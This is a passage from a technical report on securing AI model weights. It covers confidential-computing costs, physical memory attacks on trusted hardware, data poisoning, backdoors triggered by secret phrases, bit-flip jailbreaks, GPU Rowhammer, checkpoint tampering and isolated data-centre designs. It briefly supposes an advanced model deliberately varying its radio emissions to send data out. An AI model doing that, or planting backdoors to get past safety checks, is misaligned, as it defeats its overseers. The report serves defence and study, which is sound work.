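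Encrypting traffic between GPUs takes 10 to 18 percent of the links' bandwidth, and software cannot remove this overhead. The effect on the whole service depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. They exchange a lot while processing a prompt and much less while generating the answer, so the overhead is proportionally larger when answers are short. Operators can reduce it by splitting the model across fewer GPUs. Four B200s had half the loss of eight B200s and delivered 94 percent as much output.

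Loading also takes longer. The encrypted link to each GPU carried about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. Loading the example model onto eight GPUs in parallel would therefore take between 12 and 36 seconds instead of about 2.5, a minor delay for an engine that takes minutes to start.

Training across many servers is a much bigger problem. In confidential mode, a network card cannot move data directly into or out of a Blackwell GPU's memory, so data traveling between servers has to pass through the host over the slow encrypted link. A DGX B300's network cards are rated at 100 GB per second per GPU, about ten times what that link can carry. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training on more than one server, but the loss would probably be far above the 10 to 12 percent they found within one. Reinforcement learning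 systems would also slow down, because they send new weights to other servers after every step. Confidential computing on Blackwell therefore looks practical for serving a finished model but not for large training runs.

An emerging standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), might remove this obstacle. It lets a virtual machine admit a GPU or network card to its protected area, so that the machine and the device can exchange data directly. The hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used did not support it yet. If virtual machines admit network cards this way, the flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in its network cards in 2026 would matter more.

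Neither group tested whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with secure boot disabled, so they did not measure the speed of a fully secured machine.

### Why the SL5 draft asks for more

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect weights even if an attacker controls the host or has physical access to the hardware. In their draft standard, they identify three ways current products fall short.

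On Blackwell, the GPU relies on the host processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. Protecting the weights therefore depends on the Intel or AMD hardware, the NVIDIA hardware, and the operating system inside the virtual machine. The draft calls for the accelerator itself to control which parts of its memory the host may read, and to keep its keys where the host can't reach them.

Commercial makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. The draft calls for protection against tampering wherever weights are unencrypted, including in the accelerator's cores and memory. For example, the chip might erase its sensitive data if someone tries to open it.

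The remaining weakness is the composition attack, in which an attacker combines operations that are each allowed. A GPU must be able to copy data within its memory and send results to the host. An attacker who can make it copy part of the weights into the area for results, and then send the results, can steal that part of the weights. Checking the signatures of the programs that perform these two operations would not prevent this, because both programs are genuine.

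Thiergart and colleagues suggest two defences. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the laboratory could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of them leaks weights. A laboratory could merge the operations without the chip maker's help, but the software would be harder to write. Closing the other gaps requires changes to the chips, which take years, so the draft advises laboratories to approach manufacturers while new chips are still being designed. It also advises them to test a sample of the accelerators they receive, for instance by checking that the host cannot read protected memory.

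### Ascend-CC: trusting only the accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues point to a research design that addresses two of these gaps. In *Ascend-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for Huawei, modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A AI accelerator so that it does not rely on the host processor for protection. The host still passes data to the accelerator and starts its work, but the researchers assume that an attacker controls the host completely.

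The developer of the model and the user who sends requests each agree on a secret key with the accelerator. Its chip holds an identity key from the factory, which lets it prove to them that it is genuine and runs approved firmware. A request then goes through these steps:

1. The host copies the encrypted weights, programs and request into the accelerator's memory and tells it to start.
2. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory. If this fails, it stops.
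3. It checks that the programs are the developer's and that they will run in the order the developer specified.
4. It decrypts the weights and the request and runs the model.
5. It encrypts the answer with the user's key, and only then lets the host read that part of its memory.
6. It overwrites the request with zeros before the next one arrives. The weights stay decrypted and closed to the host.

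The accelerator must shut out the host before it decrypts the weights, because otherwise the host could copy them before losing access. The check in step 3 is meant to stop composition attacks. If the host adds a copying operation, the sequence changes and the accelerator will not run it.

Dhar and colleagues found that encryption generally added less than 0.1 percent to the time per request for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A model with 125 million parameters took 16 percent longer on very short requests and 0.9 percent longer on long ones, because the fixed time that encryption adds is a larger share of a short calculation.

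These tests used one accelerator with 32 GB of memory, handling one request at a time. The example model would need more than 30 such accelerators, and the tests do not show the overhead of protecting the traffic between them. Dhar and colleagues also leave out side channels and give only an informal argument that the design is secure. The design still relies on Huawei's firmware, and a flaw there would expose everything. But it shows that, at least on this chip, changes to firmware and other software can exclude the host without new hardware.

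### Reading encrypted memory with second-hand equipment

Makers of confidential computing hardware have long excluded physical attacks from their threat models, and some of their customers assumed that such attacks required an expensive laboratory. Earlier research put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, demonstrated a physical attack using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

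Researchers built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a server's memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record the traffic between them. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The data they recorded was encrypted, but Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always has the same encrypted form. An attacker can therefore recognise a value without being able to decrypt it.

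This is enough to recover a signing key. For each signature, the processor generates a secret number that it uses only once, and fills a small table with precomputed values. It works through the secret number a few bits at a time, using them to choose which table entry to read. The attacker records what each encrypted entry looks like as the processor fills the table, and later compares the entries the processor reads with that record. Each match reveals a few more bits of the secret number. From that number and the finished signature, the attacker can calculate the signing key.

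The attacker needs both physical access and root access to the host. The equipment could monitor only one of the server's many memory channels, so Chuang and colleagues changed the host's operating system to place the relevant data on that channel. They also forced the processor to fetch the data from memory instead of from its cache. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes.

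On an up-to-date Intel server, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that Intel's attestation depends on, which let them sign a false report for any software on any computer. The attack also defeated the GPU's attestation, although the GPU's keys remained safe. They passed NVIDIA's check by presenting the forged processor report with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, while they ran programs with no protection. On AMD's newest servers, they recovered a signing key from inside a protected virtual machine.

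The researchers did not recover any model weights. Their method is poorly suited to reading weights directly, because it works when the attacker knows which few values to expect, and weights can take far too many. But a thief who has the encrypted weights needs only the key. The thief could use a forged attestation report to make an ordinary program look like a protected virtual machine, and the laboratory's key server would then send the key to that program.

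If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could forge the report without touching the server that runs the model. They could buy another server, extract its attestation key and use that to sign the report. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend that key servers accept only specific processors in places known to be secure. That would stop an attacker who bought a server, but not one who can open one of the accepted machines. The researchers also extracted another program's private key from protected memory, so an attacker inside the building might obtain the weight key without forging a report.

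The Hacker News (2025) reported TEE.fail weeks after two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Both earlier attacks worked on DDR4, the older type of server memory. WireTap used an interposer costing less than $1,000 to recover an Intel attestation key. Battering RAM needed about $50 of parts and redirected the processor's memory requests, which let an attacker replay or replace encrypted data. TEE.fail extended such attacks to DDR5, which current servers use.

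Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. According to the forum post, Intel assigned no CVE number and AMD planned no firmware updates. Intel also told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Servers already in use will therefore stay vulnerable until their owners replace them, so a laboratory has to control who has physical access to them.

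A design like Ascend-CC would resist the published attack better, because the host's memory never contains the decrypted weights or the keys to them. An attacker would have to tap the accelerator itself.

### Renting from a cloud company the laboratory does not fully trust

Suppose a laboratory rents 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each to run the example model. The cloud company's administrators have root access to every host and control the DPUs, while the laboratory runs the key server in its own building. How well confidential computing protects the weights depends on who at the cloud company tries to steal them.

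Confidential computing helps most against a dishonest administrator who works remotely, or an outsider who has stolen an administrator's password. Either could otherwise copy the weights from host memory, but instead they find encrypted files, encrypted memory and a GPU that blocks their access. They could still look for a flaw in the processor's protection, and researchers have found several. They could also shut the service down, which confidential computing is not designed to prevent.

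A bribed technician can attach an interposer but also needs control of the host's operating system, which may require an accomplice or a stolen password. This makes the theft harder, but RAND thought a well-organised criminal group was more likely than not to succeed at either bribery or planting a device. The cloud company could require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server, and the laboratory could ask for evidence that it does.

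If the company itself wants the weights, or a government can force it to hand them over, the same organisation has both physical access and control of the host. It can take as long as it likes and choose a server on the key server's list. Against this opponent, confidential computing on current Intel and AMD servers adds some cost and delay but should not be the laboratory's main defence.

A thief might also get in through a flaw in the laboratory's own inference engine, which confidential computing does not prevent. The cloud company's DPUs and switches cannot read the encrypted traffic, but they can count the bytes and limit how many leave. Because the cloud company controls this limit and the laboratory controls who can decrypt the weights, a remote attacker who compromises only one of them cannot quickly steal the model. For this to work, the laboratory has to tell the cloud company how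 much traffic its service normally sends.

At the 3 percent loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight GPUs, the laboratory would need about 31 extra servers to serve the same number of users. If it used unmodified software and lost 35 percent, it would need about 540. The cost of 31 servers is modest for protection against remote theft, but the cost of 540 might persuade a laboratory to leave confidential mode off. The laboratory should also plan for short answers, which lose more performance, and test the model at full load. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the larger model reached its maximum throughput with about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode, so measurements on a lightly used server would have underestimated the capacity needed.

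## Altering a model instead of stealing it

Encryption and egress limits keep an attacker from obtaining model weights. An attacker may instead want to alter the model while its owner goes on trusting it. Tampering is any change to a model's weights, training data, code or computation that its owner did not authorise. Some tampering makes a model worse. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the harmful behaviour appears only when a request contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as an odd phrase. A model with a backdoor might refuse dangerous requests from everyone except people who know the phrase.

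A saboteur may need to move only a few bytes into the building, whereas a thief has to move a terabyte out. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, a paper on memory attacks, cite a study called *PrisonBreak*. According to its title, at most 25 targeted bit flips can jailbreak a language model, which means making it answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A 43-bit number can identify any one of the example model's eight trillion bits, so a list of 25 fits in about 135 bytes. An egress limit does not restrict incoming data. The attacker still has to work out which bits to flip, which probably requires access to the weights, but could do that on the compromised servers without sending anything out.

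### Training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker can poison it by planting harmful examples, without breaking into anything. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger and then random gibberish. They then added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much less predictable the models' text became.

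The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The models then wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

At the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the example model would train on 20 trillion tokens. The 250 documents, about 2 megabytes of text, would then supply one token in 48 million. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the tests was about 77 times smaller. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples.

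Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

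The later training uses separate data, often from outside contractors whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on examples in which it refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard tests barely changed. An intruder who can overwrite stored weights could train a copy of the model in the same way and replace the original with it, without poisoning anyone's data.

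The usual check on training data is screening. In a draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose that laboratories hold all outside data in a separate staging area until an automated screen has passed it, and that people then review what the screen flags, or at least a sample of it. They also say the best available screens are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Screening is hard partly because there are so many documents. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the example model trains on 20 billion documents. A screen that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would send reviewers 20 million harmless documents and at most 250 poisoned ones. An imperfect screen still helps. If it stopped 90 percent of the poisoned documents, the attacker would have to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. That may not be difficult, though. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that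 an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia.

A DPU does not protect against this, because the poisoned documents arrive through an approved channel as ordinary data. A hash of the finished data set can show that nobody changed it later, but not that it was clean at the start.

### Stored checkpoints

Cryptography gives a much firmer check on weights already in storage. The developer computes a hash of each weight file, lists the hashes in a small file called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. Before a server loads the model, it recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. An attacker who cannot obtain a valid signature therefore has to stop the server from checking, or change the weights when nobody is checking them.

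A server might check a model's weights by hashing the file, then read the file a second time to load it. An attacker who controls the storage system could supply the genuine file for the first read and an altered one for the second, so the server has to hash the same bytes that it loads. An intruder with root access to the host could also wait until the check is over and then change the weights in host or GPU memory.

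A signature check won't catch the substitution of an old checkpoint, because the old signature stays valid. An attacker might substitute an early version that refuses fewer dangerous requests. The manifest therefore needs a version number, and servers need to check that it matches the current version.

Conversions also interrupt the chain of signatures. When a developer rounds a training snapshot's weights to 8 bits, the resulting file has a new hash, so the old signature does not cover it. A tampered conversion program could insert a backdoor at this step. Developers can make the rounding exactly repeatable, so that a second machine can repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the hashes.

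Someone with signing authority can approve an altered file. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected weights, at least one of them from the most strictly vetted group. This makes it harder for one bribed engineer to replace a model, but it does not help if both people approve the hash of a file without knowing that the file has changed.

### The software that loads and runs the model

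An attacker can also change the inference engine instead of the weights. A modified engine could add hidden instructions to each request, replace some of the answers, or alter a few weights just after the hash check. The main defence is to run only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. The SL5 draft applies this rule to all code inside a weight enclave and bars engineers from writing and running code there interactively.

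The signed set should include configuration files and any standing instructions that the engine adds to requests, because changing these can alter a model's behaviour even if the programs and weights stay the same.

A valid signature, like attestation, does not rule out flaws in the approved program. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (August 2026) listed vulnerabilities in Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's software for serving models, and in two NVIDIA operating systems for network switches.

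Reviewers may also approve harmful code by mistake. The SL5 draft lets protected models write and run research experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclave before anyone has fully reviewed the code. Some of that code may later be considered for use inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may craft inputs to deceive language models that review code. A laboratory that used one model to check another's work would need some assurance that nobody had tampered with the reviewing model.

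### Accelerator memory

A program can sometimes change data in memory that it has no permission to write. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row repeatedly, so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000 workstation GPU, with error correction turned off. They searched four sections of its memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. They then shared the GPU with a program running image-recognition models and got some of that program's weights stored in the vulnerable locations.

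The effect depended on which bit of a weight flipped. Some bits of a 16-bit weight set its scale. Changing the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. The researchers made 50 attempts per model, which took around half an hour, and reported the most damaging one. One flip cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 model from 80 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

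Error correction would have repaired these single flips. It stores extra check bits with the data. Researchers think the A6000 uses a version that can correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere, and the circuit then changes the wrong bit and reports no problem. Error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent in the GPUHammer tests and used about 6.5 percent of the memory, so some owners leave it off.

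Later attacks produced far more flips on the same card. Lin and colleagues list these figures in *GPUThor*, all with error correction off:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte, A6000 | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of models |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Took over the GPU's memory, then the host |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Took over the host if the IOMMU was off |
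| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Also took over the host with error correction on |

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to change the tables that control which parts of GPU memory each program can use. This let them alter one branch (a point where a program chooses what to do next) in NVIDIA's mathematics library. Accuracy fell from as much as 80 percent to zero, but the weights did not change, so a check of the weights would have missed the attack even if it had covered the copy in GPU memory. The same access let the researchers read a language model's weights, so an attacker could use it for theft as well as tampering.

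GPUThor then defeated error correction on the A6000. The attack averaged about one error per hour that the card could detect but not correct. Each one stopped every program on the GPU until a reset, and after 18 hours the card had flagged itself for replacement. The card took about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs, which left enough time for an attack. Of 94 such errors, 26 were usable, but they gave control of the host only if its IOMMU was off. One silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. The attack took under two minutes after about four days of preparation.

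These results do not carry over directly to AI factories. GPUThor caused flips only on cards with GDDR6 graphics memory, whereas large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips in layers. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 and found most vulnerable, but did not compromise cards with the related GDDR6X and GDDR7. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM, and GPUThor found none on the similar A30.

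Nobody has shown why those cards resisted. Their memory may be sturdier or have better defences, or correction inside the memory chips may have hidden single flips. Neither team tested a data-centre GPU from the newer Hopper or Blackwell generations, although Lin and colleagues note in *GPUBreach* that NVIDIA's security notice suggests both may be affected. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* relays a report that the attack could work on the A100. The paper argues that the A100's error correction could also miss three flips, but an attacker would first have to cause them.

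The attacker also needs to run a program on the same GPU. That is realistic on a shared cloud GPU, or if an AI agent can run its own code there. It is much less likely on GPUs that only run a laboratory's own inference engine. According to the GPUHammer paper, confidential computing blocks the attack on another tenant's model because it assigns each whole GPU to a single virtual machine.

According to The Next Web, NVIDIA currently advises turning on both error correction and the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs. The IOMMU advice is hard to reconcile with the settings NVIDIA recommends for Argus. Monitoring can also miss errors. GPUThor found that the counter of corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand, and silent errors never trigger the repair system that an administrator could watch. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for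 research, told its members that the GPUThor attack has no CVE number, so an operator who tracks flaws only by CVE number could overlook it.

Error correction also cannot detect a wrong calculation, which could come from a faulty processor or from hardware that someone altered before delivery.

### A checkpoint altered before it was signed

Suppose an intruder gains access to a training cluster's storage system and replaces the final checkpoint with a backdoored version. An hour later, the laboratory's release program hashes and signs the altered checkpoint.

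Every later check then passes. The hash matches because the release program computed it from the altered file. Vault lets the inference engine read the weights because the engine is an approved program. The servers attest that they are running the right software, and the key server sends them the decryption key. Error correction preserves the altered bits like any others. If the laboratory copies the model to more data centres, each copy will pass verification and contain the backdoor.

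Signing a checkpoint earlier leaves less time to alter it undetected. Each training process could sign its part of the checkpoint when writing it to storage, so that checking the signature would reveal any later change. An intruder who controls the training host could still change the weights before the process signs them. Moving the signing key to the DPU would protect the key from that intruder, but the DPU would still sign any altered weights the host sent it.

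A training snapshot also contains some evidence of tampering. It holds a 16-bit and a 32-bit copy of each weight, and rounding the 32-bit copy should give the 16-bit one. A saboteur who changed only the 16-bit copy would leave a mismatch, though a careful one would change both.

The laboratory could also repeat part of the training on separate machines, starting from an earlier checkpoint with the recorded data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The two may not match exactly because of small rounding differences between machines, so the laboratory has to allow some difference, and a very small edit might fit within it. Repeating a random 1 percent of the intervals between checkpoints would add about 1 percent to the cost of training, but would have only a 1 percent chance of including a single altered interval. It makes sense to always repeat the last interval, because no later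 training would have weakened a backdoor inserted there.

Repeating the training would not reveal poisoned data, since a second run on the same documents would produce the same backdoor.

### Which changes need tests of the model's behaviour

File control, hashes and tests of behaviour detect different changes.

| Change | File control on the DPU | Hashes and signatures | Tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
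| An unapproved program overwrites the weight file | Blocks it | Detect it | Not needed |
| A compromised update program writes altered weights | Allows it | Detect it | Not needed |
| An intruder changes weights in memory after loading | Does not detect it | Do not detect it | Detect severe damage |
| Someone alters a checkpoint before signing | Blocks it only if the rules cover that storage | Do not detect it | Detect a backdoor only if they find it |
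| An attacker poisons the training data | Does not detect it | Do not detect it | Detect a backdoor only if they find it |

Severe damage is easy to test for. An operator can ask each server a fixed set of questions at startup and at intervals afterwards. A server with the damage from GPUHammer would get almost all of them wrong.

Repeating real requests on a second server is a better test for subtle changes. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed this to detect stolen weights hidden in answers, but it would also help detect a server whose weights or code someone had altered. If an attacker used a trigger on the altered server and that request was in the sample, the second server would give a different answer. The operator would not have to know the trigger. The method fails if both servers loaded the same altered checkpoint.

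In that case, testers have to find the backdoor in the model itself, and they cannot realistically guess the trigger. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, and trying a million per second would take about 250 years. Near misses may not help either, since Souly and colleagues found that their backdoored models mostly behaved normally when a prompt contained a similar trigger. Ordinary tests of ability would not raise suspicion, because the models' scores hardly changed. Testers can look for unusual behaviour in other ways, but a clean result would not prove that the model has no backdoor.

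All of these attacks were experiments on models or hardware the researchers controlled. Help Net Security describes poisoning a rival state's training data as a low-cost method of sabotage but gives no example of a state doing so. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that none has happened, because a model's owner has no reason to look for a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered.

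## Data centres built for isolation

More than half of the attack routes that would probably work for the most capable states avoid the host or need no break-in, so a better-protected server does little to block them. Designers who plan for such attackers isolate the whole data centre, including its network, its rooms and the people who enter them. Two proposals from 2026 take this approach. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March, covers training, research and a laboratory's own use of its models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August, covers only inference, the running of a finished model.

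### The SL5 draft: no outside connection

The industry task force behind the draft has working groups on machines, networks, software, suppliers and staff, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This first draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

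The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, but encrypted links can extend it over several sites, including an office in San Francisco. It contains the weight enclaves, which are single-building networks that hold the protected weights. No network may connect two enclaves directly, so large transfers between them require encrypted drives.

All traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so someone who taps the line has to defeat both. This protects against one compromised supplier, like Crypto AG, but not against a flaw that both devices share. The second device also adds a point of failure, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to keep the link running safely when one device stops.

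All the network's equipment, and every desk from which someone can use it, must be in a "Red Zone", an area built to the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms containing secret material. Its walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, without windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

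Shielding blocks the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off, and separate power equipment stops outsiders from learning about the computers' activity through the power line. Racks that process protected weights need a second layer of shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Thiergart and colleagues want to stop spies from picking up these signals and an advanced model from deliberately varying them to send messages out.

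### A researcher's request under the SL5 draft

Suppose a researcher in the San Francisco office wants to put a question to a protected model in a distant data centre.

1. The researcher enters the Red Zone and uses a wired terminal. If the question includes a document from outside, the laboratory has already screened it in a separate staging area.
2. The question passes through two encryption devices at the office and the matching pair at the data centre.
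3. It crosses from the wider SL5 network into the weight enclave, where only tested and signed programs can run.
4. The host passes the encrypted question to an accelerator. The accelerator closes its memory to the host, decrypts the question and runs the model.
5. The software removes the model's intermediate reasoning to save bandwidth, and the accelerator encrypts the answer before it lets the host read it.
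6. The answer leaves the enclave over a link with a hardware cap and returns through the encryption devices.

The fourth and fifth steps require accelerators with better isolation than current products offer. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether such chips will be available in time.

A paying customer could not send the same question, because the public cannot reach any system on the SL5 network. The draft assumes that a laboratory close to automating AI research will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If that assumption is wrong, SL5 protection would cost the laboratory its main source of income from that model. It could still sell access to weaker models kept outside the SL5 network.

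### RAND's design: one-way links and fixed software

RAND's secure inference data centre is meant to answer requests from outside without giving the sender a way in. It relies on data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. A common kind uses an optical fibre with only a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so a stolen password cannot reverse the flow.

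Okhravi, Sheldon and Haines stress in *Data Diodes in Support of Trustworthy Cyber Infrastructure* that operators need to understand both what diodes protect and what they don't. Harmful data can still travel in the permitted direction. The receiver also cannot confirm over the same link that a message arrived, so the sender may have to include extra data for repairing errors.

RAND combines diodes with strict partitioning of the system and formally verified protocols for communication between its parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. Amazon's work on Nitro showed that this is laborious even for one small component, so RAND's design has few features and uses formal methods for the components that need the most assurance.

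These elements could fit together as follows when an emergency agency asks a model to compare flood reports:

1. A computer outside the protected area converts the request to a fixed format and sends it through an inbound diode.
2. A small gateway inside checks the format and length, and discards anything that does not conform.
3. The part of the system that holds the weights runs the model. Its software stays the same while the data centre is in service.
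4. A separate gateway checks the answer's format and length and sends it through an outbound diode.

To exploit the inference engine with a malformed request, an attacker would first have to get the request past the inbound gateway. Proving that the gateway works is far more realistic than proving that an inference engine does. But the proof would cover only the format of requests, and a correctly formatted request can still contain text that manipulates the model.

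The outbound diode prevents anyone from using the outgoing link to send commands in. An intruder could still steal the weights by hiding pieces of them in the answers, so the operator would also need an egress limit.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe similar choices for an AI data centre that has to withstand attacks by a state. They started from the losses the owner could not accept and removed every unnecessary process and feature. Their data centre has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. Its users have to accept delays and interruptions.

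Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside". A DPU in an ordinary AI server is one such control. Their presentation includes no measurements to support this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the attacks on DPUs, in which extra services and management functions gave attackers more ways in.

### Which routes these designs close

Both proposals restrict several routes that remain open when an operator relies on a DPU.

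| Route a DPU leaves open | SL5 draft | RAND's design |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen password for the DPUs' management system | The thief must also get onto a network with no outside connection | No password can reverse a one-way link |
| Network ports that bypass the DPU | A hardware cap limits all data that leaves the enclave | Strict partitioning limits the connections between parts |
| Equipment attached to a server's memory | Vetted staff work in pairs, and accelerators resist tampering | Few people can get near the equipment |
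| A flaw in the inference engine | Only signed code runs, and the cap slows theft | Checks on messages make the flaw harder to reach |

Fixed software is hard for attackers to change, but this also prevents the operator from repairing it quickly. If someone discovers a serious flaw, the operator must either keep running the flawed version or shut down until a carefully checked replacement is ready.

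Attackers can sometimes reach a network that is isolated from outside networks, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to isolated networks among the ways to attack a laboratory. Stuxnet probably arrived on portable drives, and the SL5 draft makes drives the normal way to move large files. Each drive that enters an enclave therefore needs as much checking as a network connection would.

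An altered chip is harder to deal with because it arrives in a delivery the buyer has approved. The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical parts, for example with X-rays, and for several suppliers where possible. Using several suppliers is easier for encryption devices than for the most advanced AI accelerators, which few companies make. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage operators from buying components in China. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the whole supply chain to the United States, so laboratories would need other safeguards.

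### Who may enter

The SL5 draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff complete a private version of the disclosure form that the US government uses for security clearances. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At the top two levels, it also interviews the employees and people who know them. Staff report foreign contacts from the third level up, also give notice of travel from the fourth, and accept restrictions on later jobs at the fifth.

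Only people at the fifth level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people in one zone around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness.

The effect on research offices could be much larger. Every desk with access to the SL5 network is in a Red Zone, so each researcher who works at one needs either top-level clearance or a constant escort. The draft describes top-level clearance as being for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers would have to vet many more people to that standard, find enough escorts, or limit how many researchers can use its best model.

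Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough. A company can use only records it can lawfully obtain, while a foreign intelligence agency can spend years preparing someone to pass the company's checks. The draft suggests that laboratories may need classified government contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff.

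Ordinary government clearances would not easily solve this. Thiergart said they take too long for the AI industry, and that a very high share of its technical staff are not US citizens. She also warned that dividing information as strictly as US government programmes do would slow research too much. The draft puts offices far from the data centre as a compromise, because she thought few leading engineers would move to the desert. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research techniques from the most capable states could also require limits on remote work, travel and communication.

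### What isolation costs

The SL5 draft does not estimate the financial cost of isolation. The clearest drawback is that isolation may make it infeasible to spread a training run across several sites. Accelerators normally exchange results after every step, which separate sites cannot do if large transfers have to be carried on physical drives.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that, for reinforcement learning, the sites could instead exchange gradients, the adjustments each site calculates for the model, once a day on drives. For the one-trillion-parameter example model, a set of gradients at 2 bytes per parameter would take up 2 TB, which fits on one of the DGX B300's cache drives. That amount of data is manageable, but the delay may not be. If a training step took ten seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps before receiving the others' gradients. The copies of the model would diverge,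 and someone would have to find a training method that tolerates this.

Another open question in the draft is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a capable state, even with several encryption devices in series. If so, the rule about drives might be stricter than necessary. If not, a laboratory would have to keep each large training run at a single site with enough power and accelerators for the whole run. A finished model is much less affected, because a courier can take its 1 TB of weights once to each new site, which can then run it independently.

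Another open question is whether screening for poisoned or manipulative data can ever become reliable against sophisticated attackers. Screening matters more once a laboratory cuts its network connections, because approved data is then one of the few ways an attacker can still get in. RAND's design avoids part of the problem because no models are trained in it, but it would still protect and run a model that someone had poisoned before installation.

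RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out many other uses. An emergency agency may accept an older model and slow replies if it can trust that nobody has altered the system. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks and connects it to customers' email could not use this design.

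Preparing for SL5 also takes a long time. RAND's SL3 controls are meant to take six to 12 months to put in place, whereas an SL5 laboratory needs new buildings and may have to influence the design of accelerators years before they go on sale. The task force's six-month target applies only to a laboratory that has already made these preparations.

### The dispute over whether SL5 is attainable

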